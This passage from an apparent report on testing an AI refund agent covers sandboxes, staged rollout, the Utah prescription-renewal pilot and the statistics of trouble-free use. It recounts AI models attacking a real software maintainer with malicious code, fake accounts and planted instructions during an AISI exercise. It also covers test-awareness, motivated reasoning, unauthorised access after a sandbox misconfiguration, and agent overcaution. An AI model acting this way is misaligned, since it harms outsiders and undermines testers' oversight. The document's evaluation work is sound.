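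Space engineers also test hardware beyond the loads they expect, because their predictions may be wrong and the unit that flies may be slightly weaker than the one they tested. A part that passes at the expected load may also have been close to breaking. Passing at a higher load shows that it has some margin, which matters most for hardware that nobody can repair after launch.

A comparable margin for the refund agent might look like this:

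| Margin | Expected in use | Tested in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | One order and one complaint | Several orders, conflicting evidence and a claim for $2,000 |
| Longer tasks | About six messages | Sixty messages over several days |
| Hostile messages | A fraudster who guesses at the agent's instructions | Specialists who have read the instructions and can try thousands of times |
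| Failed tools | A payment confirmation that arrives ten seconds late | A confirmation that never arrives, while the order database returns nothing |

The agent passes a test outside its envelope, such as the $2,000 claim, if it stops and calls a clerk without paying anything or inventing an answer. It does not have to settle the claim correctly.

Margins are weaker evidence for agents than for brackets. A bracket that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, but an agent can handle a difficult fraud attempt and then misread a simple return. The retailer therefore also has to test plenty of ordinary claims, and run each one more than once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which systems that sometimes succeeded were much less reliable when they had to succeed every time. If an agent has a 95% chance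 of handling a certain claim correctly, and its attempts are independent, its chance of handling that claim correctly eight times in a row is only 66%.

### What a sandbox must reproduce

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as an experiment with eight components, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The table shows how they apply to the refund agent.

| Component | For the refund agent |
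|---|---|
| U: system under test | The model with the instructions, tools, permissions and memory it will have in use |
| E: environment | Simulated customers, a copy of the order database and a test payment service |
| B: boundary | No connection to the bank, live orders or real customers |
| C: conditions that testers can vary | Messages, delays, tool failures and attacks |
| M: measurement | Logs of every message, lookup and payment |
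| I: intervention | Caps, and a switch that stops payments |
| A: artefacts kept for review | Software versions, settings, test cases and full transcripts |
| R: residual risk | Whatever the tests leave out, such as a fraud that nobody has tried |

The first row is easy to get wrong. Zhu and Cai stress that results apply to the whole configured system, because changing the commands and feedback an agent works with can change its performance even if the model stays the same. A retailer that tests its agent with a simplified refund tool is therefore testing a different system from the one it will deploy.

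Singh and colleagues grade a sandbox on fifteen dimensions to judge what it can show. Some, such as the realism of motors and hardware connections, apply mainly to robots and industrial plants. The others include how well the simulated world matches the real one, how much testers can vary and observe, whether the sandbox's boundary holds, whether someone else could repeat the test, how realistic the timing is, how credible the attacks and faults are, and whether anyone has compared the sandbox's results with results from the field.

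The retailer can measure several of these directly. It can check the simulated world by comparing test messages with last month's real ones on length, language, missing order numbers and attached photographs. It can check timing by comparing the delays of the test payment service with those of the live one, including the slowest 1%, where double payments are most likely. Engineers can check the boundary by trying to reach the bank from inside the sandbox.

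Each dimension receives a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent. A strong grade requires documented measurements that others can review. A capability that is documented and plausible but incompletely validated gets a moderate grade. If there is too little evidence to give a grade, the dimension counts as absent. The support for a claim *D* about deployment is then

L(*D*) = min e(*d*), over every dimension *d* that *D* depends on,

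where e(*d*) is the grade of dimension *d*. In other words, a claim gets no more support than its weakest necessary dimension. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two simulated settings for tool use. The logs and repeatability of such tests can be strong. But if nothing shows that permission controls would contain the agent on real accounts, the support for a claim that it is safe on them is absent, however many tasks it completes. The tests still support a narrower claim about completing tasks with the sandbox's tools.

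This rule is better than averaging, which would let good logs make up for untested payment controls. But the grades are judgements, Singh and colleagues report no new experiments, and even a full set of strong grades doesn't give a probability that the agent is safe. The rule is most useful for deciding what to measure next. If the simulated customers are weak and everything else is strong, the retailer should work on the simulated customers.

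### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a compressor, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it can notice signs that its surroundings are artificial and respond to them. It can also wrongly treat the real world as a test.

The second mistake appeared in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In an AISI hacking exercise, agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer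 into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, some by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. AISI (2026) says the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

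Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this explained the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and edited it to make the truth clearer, for example by adding that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They made as many as 16 such edits, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

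After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The retailer therefore can't tell whether its agent will respect a rule by asking whether it understands the rule.

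Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the date being in 2026, which was correct. All the poor reasons that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they lack the training data to confirm that.

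It is hard to define a relevant environment for an agent. An engineer can work out from physics that gravity affects a radiator and the date does not. Nobody can yet derive a list of the conditions that affect a language model, so a detail that testers consider harmless, such as the date, may change what it does.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried, and the other four models did so in at most 8% of runs.

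The low scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, so it might attempt delivery against an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's attacks may overstate what it would do on a real network, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

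These were hacking exercises, and the researchers have no evidence on how far the findings extend to other work. A refund agent has fewer tools and far less room to improvise. But a model can also mistake real use for a test in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation during internal use. At that rate, the refund agent would show such signs in about 38 of the 5,000 cases it handles each day in broad use. Few of those might end badly, but an agent that thinks a customer is fictional has less reason to be careful with the money.

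Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models suspected a test mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, which training can easily make unreliable as evidence. Google found in October 2026 that penalising written reasoning hid shortcuts. If a developer trains a model to stop mentioning tests or rule-breaking, testers may lose the signs they were looking for while the behaviour continues. The retailer should ask its model supplier whether training penalised the model's written reasoning, and should take its evidence of payments from the payment log.

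### Benchmark scores and real work

A sandbox can also mislead when the agent behaves normally, because test tasks tend to be cleaner than real ones. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. One of these, Fable 5.2, had just set the index's record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

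An earlier round of the comparison covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the criteria it uses for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

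The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds a similar gap in freelance work. Human judges rated the work of the best agent, which used Fable 5, at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. That rate is low, but it is up from 2.5% for the best agent when the measure was first released, so a retailer should not rely on old results as evidence for or against an agent's ability.

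Refunds are probably an easier case. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Settling a claim under a written policy is more like that charting task than like designing an experiment. The retailer should still use Epoch's method and grade complete cases by the standard it applies to clerks. A supervisor would send back a case in which the agent paid the correct amount but promised the customer a replacement that doesn't exist.

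### Making sandbox results carry over

Building tests from real events can make them more representative. AISI's replays began from an actual transcript, so the model faced the situation that had caused the trouble. The retailer can do the same with claims that clerks have already settled, using the customers' original words and restarting the agent partway through difficult conversations. This removes some, but not all, of the signs that let an agent recognise an invented test. The original summary of the AISI run contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers had to replace with neutral ones. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome.

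Testers can at least measure how often the agent recognizes that it is being tested. They can search its reasoning for remarks about being in a test, ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for, and compare its behavior in runs with and without such remarks. If it pays fewer doubtful claims when it suspects a test, its overall error rate in the sandbox probably understates the rate in real use.

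Failures in a sandbox deserve more weight than passes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation, because models say this in real settings too. If the refund agent pays a simulated fraudster and says the customer was obviously fictional, the retailer should still record a serious failure.

Testers can check directly whether sandbox results carry over by comparing them with results on matching real tasks. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a method for testing robots in which researchers run the same control programs on matching real and simulated tasks, then check whether both settings rank the programs in the same order. A simulation can get the order right even if its success rates are wrong. The retailer could make a similar comparison once its agent is in limited use, by rebuilding each week's real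 claims in the sandbox. Suppose the agent makes errors on 0.3% of claims in the sandbox and 0.6% in use. The sandbox would understate the error rate too much to show whether the agent meets the 0.5% target, but it might still show which of two versions is better. The comparison would be of little help in predicting fraud, because fraudsters may behave quite differently once they know that the agent pays out.

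Fault injection means breaking things on purpose to see how the system responds. For the refund agent, testers can make the order lookup return another customer's order, or hide instructions in a photograph. Singh and colleagues warn against choosing convenient faults over credible attackers. A person who reads each refusal and changes tactics is a much better test than a script that sends "ignore your instructions" a thousand times, because the script mostly tests whether the agent resists that sentence.

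Some of the faults should make the task impossible, because testers otherwise have little chance to see what an agent does when it has no legitimate way to finish. The security news site Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured its exercises, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI believed this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. The retailer should include customers whose claims the agent can neither pay nor refuse, and check that it calls a clerk instead of splitting the refund or inventing an approval.

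Tests like these need to be securely isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In all four, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One case, from January 2026, was missed in Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found only in August. A refund sandbox can fail in the same way if a developer copies live payment credentials into it, and the agent would then pay out real money in tests designed to make it misbehave.

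### Criteria for leaving the sandbox

If the retailer applied the weakest-link rule to the claim that its agent is safe with real customers, the agent could never leave the sandbox. The claim depends on evidence that sandbox results transfer to real use, and the retailer can't get that evidence until the agent has been in real use. Even the established kinds of sandbox that Singh and colleagues reviewed lacked strong evidence of transfer.

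The solution is to make a smaller claim. Singh and colleagues note that when an independent control enforces a safety limit, the safety claim can rest mainly on that control, even if nobody has verified the model. The payment service provides such a control by enforcing the refund agent's caps. Before putting the agent into limited use, the retailer therefore needs to show that losses will stay within $10,000 a day whatever the agent does, that clerks will notice errors, and that the agent is good enough to be worth trying. The caps are ordinary software that works the same way inside and outside the sandbox, so test results for them carry over far better than results for the model's judgement.

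To test the controls, engineers can replace the model with a simple program that tries to break every rule. It requests $51, sends a 201st refund, requests other customers' orders and keeps submitting payments after a manager has switched payments off. The controls have to stop it every time, because controls that work only when the agent cooperates aren't independent of it.

The retailer might set these criteria before the tests begin:

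| Question | Evidence | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Does it settle ordinary claims correctly? | Past claims in their original words, each run several times | At most 0.5% wrong refunds, overall and in each main product group |
| Can fraudsters manipulate it? | Specialists attack the complete agent | No successful attack in the final round, after fixes for all earlier ones |
| Does it stop when it should? | Claims beyond the envelope and claims with no permitted solution | It calls a clerk, without splitting refunds or inventing approvals |
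| Does it cope with failed tools? | Late, missing and wrong responses | No double payments and no false reports |
| Do the limits hold without its cooperation? | The rule-breaking program | The controls block every forbidden action |
| Does the sandbox resemble real use? | Comparison with recent messages and tool delays | No large difference that the retailer has not tested separately |
| Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | Its reasoning, questions afterwards and matched runs | No sign of better conduct in the runs where it suspects a test |
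| Is the list of failure modes settling down? | Incidents from varied tests | No new rows in the final round |

Testing the 0.5% criterion takes enough claims for the confidence bounds to rule out luck. For the fraud criterion, specialists' failure to manipulate the agent doesn't establish a rate of 1 in 100,000, because nobody knows how their attempts compare with those real fraudsters will make. It shows only that known attacks no longer work, which may be enough to justify risking $50 a refund but not $500.

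Money caps also don't limit privacy breaches or false promises. To protect privacy, the order lookup should return only the logged-in customer's orders, and the rule-breaking program can test that too. The retailer has no equally reliable control over what the agent writes to customers. If the retailer can't reduce false promises to a level it would accept from a clerk, it can let the agent start by paying refunds and sending fixed messages, and keep free-text messages in the sandbox until later.

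## Moving from the sandbox to limited real use

The caps make a trial with real customers affordable, but the retailer still has to decide whether to start the agent at 200 refunds a day or at ten. Makers of medical devices face this choice with much more at stake, and US rules for their first trials on people are unusually detailed.

### How medical devices first reach patients

A maker generally can't supply a new high-risk device to patients until the FDA approves it, and the FDA generally won't approve it without results from patients. The investigational device exemption therefore lets the maker supply an unapproved device for a clinical study if the FDA and an ethics committee have approved the plan and the patients give informed consent.

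The first such study is often an early feasibility study, which the FDA's 2013 guidance describes as generally having fewer than 10 initial participants. The FDA allows one when more laboratory or animal tests can't practically answer the maker's questions, and it accepts less prior evidence than for a larger trial. Testing an implant in ten patients can reveal that surgeons struggle to position it, but can't show that the implant is safe, since a complication affecting 1 patient in 100 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them.

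Enrolment can then grow in steps. Under what the FDA calls staged approval, a study starts with some of its planned patients while the maker answers the remaining questions. For example, a maker might treat three patients, follow them for a month and show the data to an independent board before treating seven more.

The plan can also set stopping rules, such as a pause after any death that the device may have caused. Whatever the plan says, federal regulations require the maker to end the affected part of the study if it determines that an unexpected harmful effect poses an unreasonable risk. It must do so within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect. In five days the refund agent would pay another 1,000 refunds, so its stopping rules have to take effect much faster.

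### Utah's prescription agent

Utah is trying a similar sequence with an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a supervised pilot, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore resembles a device trial supervised by the state.

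The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets the terms under which an AI agent can renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The agent checks a prescription network for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the agent can grant it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

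The agent may renew 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critique in JAMA Health Forum. It may not start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, although Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that pain medications were excluded. The list also includes two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, so "routine renewals" covers drugs with very different risks. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache remedies.

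The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it means 250 patients in total, while Medical Economics reported 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the state's approval.

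The new rule is much better. Under the old one, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been renewing blood-pressure pills, and the agent would then have started renewing blood thinners without prior review, on almost no evidence. Counting prescriptions instead of patients has a small drawback, because one person with three medicines can count three times, and these aren't fully independent tests of how well the agent takes a medical history.

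### Two agreement figures

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, and Utah officials told Medical Economics that this analysis helped them decide to go ahead. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports lower agreement in the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

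The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't mean that the agent got worse. The first comes from urgent care, where patients arrive with a new complaint. The top diagnoses in that study matched in only 81% of cases, but a plan can match even when the diagnosis doesn't, since two clinicians who disagree about which virus a patient has may both recommend rest and fluids. In the pilot, physicians judged whether the agent had gathered enough information to justify a particular renewal, which is a narrower question and probably easier to answer "no" to.

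The 91% also leaves out the 28% of cases that the agent escalated. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. So out of every 100 requests, they agreed with about 66 renewals and 19 escalations, or 85 decisions. In most of the other 15, the agent was too careful, which takes up a physician's time but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a third figure. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. But rereading only the disputed cases can only raise the agreement rate, and second physicians might have questioned some of the approved cases if they had reread those too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds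 that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This is encouraging, though it would also be true of a mediocre agent if physicians often disagreed among themselves.

None of these figures shows whether patients were harmed. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the agent and the physician could both miss it and be counted as agreeing. As a remedy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

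### Who checks the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, and the state refused. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but it doesn't support starting the second, when physicians will no longer review renewals in advance.

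The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance. According to the March critique in JAMA Health Forum, there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published the five-month results, begun an independent review, and set up a working group with the board.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, records no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its agent and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. According to the report, outside specialists who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. Reviewing 250 ordinary patients would probably not reveal these, since few of them would have tried to trick the agent. The state did not yet have robust evidence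 of benefits.

About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase. Its original term ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Utah has since expanded the wider programme. On 5 October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Four days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described Doctronic's pilot alongside those of three other companies and reported that two large health systems had signed on.

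### Writing a gate that an agent can fail

A gate is a decision point at which someone compares the evidence with criteria set in advance. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent and how often patients ask for a human. But it doesn't set the scores needed to advance, such as the percentage of recommendations physicians must agree with.

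Utah has stricter rules for its newer care pathway pilots, in which an agent may diagnose a condition and recommend treatment. These rules include "hard stops", which are circumstances, such as pregnancy, in which the acne agent must block or escalate a case.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | One physician reviews each renewal before it goes out | Two independent physicians review each prescription before it goes out |
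| Required to advance | 250 prescriptions in the medication group and the state's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Physicians review cases weekly, afterwards |
| Third stage | Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals | Monthly audit of at least 10%, plus every adverse event |
| Way back | The state can change or cancel the pilot | A severe event pauses autonomous operation and restores full review |

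Only the first stage in Doctronic's column has published results. The later stages are still plans, and nobody yet knows whether physicians who review renewals afterwards would catch a bad one before the patient had taken much of the medicine.

The 95% threshold is an improvement, but it still needs a definition. Doctronic's agent would fail it if only the first physician's agreement counted (91%), but pass if agreement from either of two physicians was enough (97%). The retailer should therefore write down beforehand who judges each refund, what information they see, and how it will count disagreements.

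Two other features of Utah's rules are worth copying. A company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, however long the pilot has run, and the state tries to write its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. The second is hard to maintain. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been overcautious. That might well help patients, but the evidence so far came from the more cautious version, so a change like this calls for requalification.

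### Four ways to begin

An owner can give an agent its first real work in several ways, which differ in what they risk and what they reveal.

In the safest option, often called shadow mode, the agent receives each customer's message and records what it would do, while a clerk settles the claim without seeing its answer. Customers are unaffected, and because the clerk hasn't seen the agent's answer, agreement between them is stronger evidence that the agent is right. Where they disagree, a third person can judge both answers without knowing which is whose. The main weakness is that the agent never affects the conversation. If it would have asked for a photograph and the clerk didn't, nobody learns what the photograph would have shown. Shadow mode also can't show how fraudsters would react to the agent. It would have suited Doctronic poorly, since much of its agent's work is questioning the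 patient.

The next option is to let the agent deal with customers but have a reviewer approve each action it proposes, as in Doctronic's first phase. This tests the whole conversation, including the questions the agent asks. It is safe only if the reviewers are careful, and reviewing takes up much of the time the agent saves. If a clerk takes two minutes to check each refund, checking 200 refunds a day takes almost seven hours.

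A third approach is to let the agent act alone only where people can undo the result. Fraudsters rarely return refunds, but the retailer can make refunds reversible by having the payment service hold each one for 24 hours, or by paying in store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. People can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time, so a 24-hour hold is of little use when clerks check payments weekly. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has collected it has the same problem.

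Finally, the agent can act immediately, under caps. Only this arrangement tests what the retailer wants to buy, an agent that pays refunds without waiting for a clerk. The caps limit losses but don't prevent individual errors.

Shadow mode gives the cleanest comparison with clerks, and caps give the most realistic test, so most owners would probably do best to use several of these in order. An owner could reasonably skip shadow mode if the work depends on the agent asking its own questions, or skip the approval stage if reviewing the work would take as long as doing it.

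### What approvals prove

When clerks approve 99.6% of an agent's proposals, it is tempting to conclude that 0.4% were wrong. That would be true only if the clerks caught every error. If they wrongly correct few good proposals, then roughly

true error rate = correction rate ÷ share of errors that reviewers catch.

If the correction rate is 0.4% and clerks catch only half of the errors, the agent's true error rate is 0.8%, well above the retailer's target of 0.5%. The approval log would show the same correction rate for an agent that met the target with a true error rate of 0.4%, if clerks caught every error. A falling correction rate may therefore mean that the agent is improving or that the clerks have stopped reading.

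There is good reason to expect the second. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Refund claims aren't images, so the exact rates won't apply, but the clerks are also searching for something that becomes rarer as the agent improves. They are therefore likely to miss a larger share of its errors as it gets better.

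People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which may be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose behavior they know.

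The change weakens the evidence for qualification, though. When an action is approved automatically, the owner learns only that nobody stopped it. Programmers can also often see quickly whether code works, whereas a clerk who approves a wrong refund may never learn of the mistake. The retailer should therefore not let clerks choose how much to review during the trial, even if they come to trust the agent.

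The retailer can measure the clerks' attention by planting errors. For example, a supervisor could add five wrong proposals a day to the queue of 200, with the payment service set to block any that a clerk approves. After 20 working days, the retailer would know what share of the 100 planted errors the clerks caught and could use that share in the formula. It will slightly overstate how well the clerks catch the agent's own errors, because planting errors makes mistakes more common than usual and because the supervisor's mistakes may be easier to spot. To correct for this, a second clerk can settle a sample of approved claims without seeing the agent's proposal or the first clerk's decision.

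Review times are easier to check. If a typical approval takes four seconds, the clerk can't have read the customer's message and the order, so the retailer shouldn't count those approvals as evidence.

### The refund agent's first stage

The retailer could combine these methods into five steps. The limits of $50 a refund and 200 refunds a day apply throughout, and the agent sends only fixed messages.

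| Step | What the agent does | What people do | Most it can pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Records what it would pay | Clerks settle every claim without seeing its answer | Nothing |
| 2. First ten refunds | Proposes one refund at a time | A clerk approves each, and the team reads the full record before the next | $500 |
| 3. Approval queue | Proposes up to 200 refunds | Clerks approve each one, with planted errors among them | $10,000, if clerks approve everything |
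| 4. Held payments | Orders refunds, which the payment service holds for 24 hours | Clerks check every refund during the hold | $10,000, if nobody cancels anything |
| 5. Immediate payments | Pays refunds at once | Clerks check every refund by the end of the next day | $10,000 |

The second step draws on early feasibility studies. Ten refunds are too few to measure an error rate of 0.5%, but they can show that customers don't understand the agent's questions or that the payment log lacks information the clerks need. The retailer can fix such problems cheaply before the next step and rerun the sandbox tests that the fixes affect.

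To leave the third step, the agent has to have an estimated error rate of at most 0.5%, after adjusting for the errors that clerks miss. The retailer should count refunds separately for each main product group, as Utah now does for medicines, so that thousands of simple T-shirt claims don't qualify the agent to judge broken laptops. The number of refunds needed in each group has to be worked out statistically, and it is far larger for serious failures than for ordinary errors.

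The stopping rules should halt all payments immediately after one serious failure. Stopping after a single wrong refund would be too strict, because an agent exactly on the 0.5% error target makes one a day on average at this volume. If the rule is five or more wrong refunds in a day, that agent would break it by chance only about once in nine months. An agent with a 2% error rate would break it on 37% of days and would have about a three-in-four chance of doing so within three days.

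After a stop, the agent returns to the approval queue until the retailer finds the cause. Someone outside the team that built the agent should choose the clerks who do the checking. Doctronic's critics fairly objected to a company's own staff grading its product, and the same objection applies just as much to a retailer that has already promised its board savings from the agent.

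## Calculating how much trouble-free use is enough

After three days of the approval queue, the retailer's clerks have reviewed 600 refunds. If they find no errors, the agent's error rate is probably low, but the retailer needs to know how low to compare it with its 0.5% target. By the same calculation, limited use would take years to produce enough refunds to judge the rate of serious failures.

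### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets each case wrong with probability p, independently of all the others. Its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2% after 250 clean cases and 0.3% after 1,000. Utah's prescription pilot uses the same case counts for its first two phases, so even a first phase with no bad renewals could not rule out a rate of one in 100.

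The true failure rate may be far below the bound. Drug regulators require the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. This does not mean that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

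The 3 comes from using 95% confidence. For 99% it becomes 4.6. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which lowers the number to 0.7. Researchers who test AI agents also use the rule. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark, calculates that it needs a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

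### Ordinary errors

For the 0.5% target, the rule gives 3 / 0.005, or 600 error-free refunds. An error doesn't disqualify the agent, but it raises the number of refunds that clerks have to review. The table shows how many refunds they have to review for each number of errors the retailer allows, and how likely two acceptable agents are to pass.

| Errors allowed | Refunds needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.4% |
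|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% | 9% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% | 11% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% | 13% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a simulated robot. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The shortest test is a poor choice, since it rejects an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% almost half the time. Allowing three errors adds less than five days to the retailer's test and rejects that agent only 7% of the time. An agent that barely meets the target will usually fail any of these tests, so an agent has to be several times better than the target to pass reliably.

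The retailer should choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 600 refunds, finds an error, extends the test to 950, finds another and extends it to 1,260. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing under any one row, but about a 9% chance if the retailer tries all three in succession.

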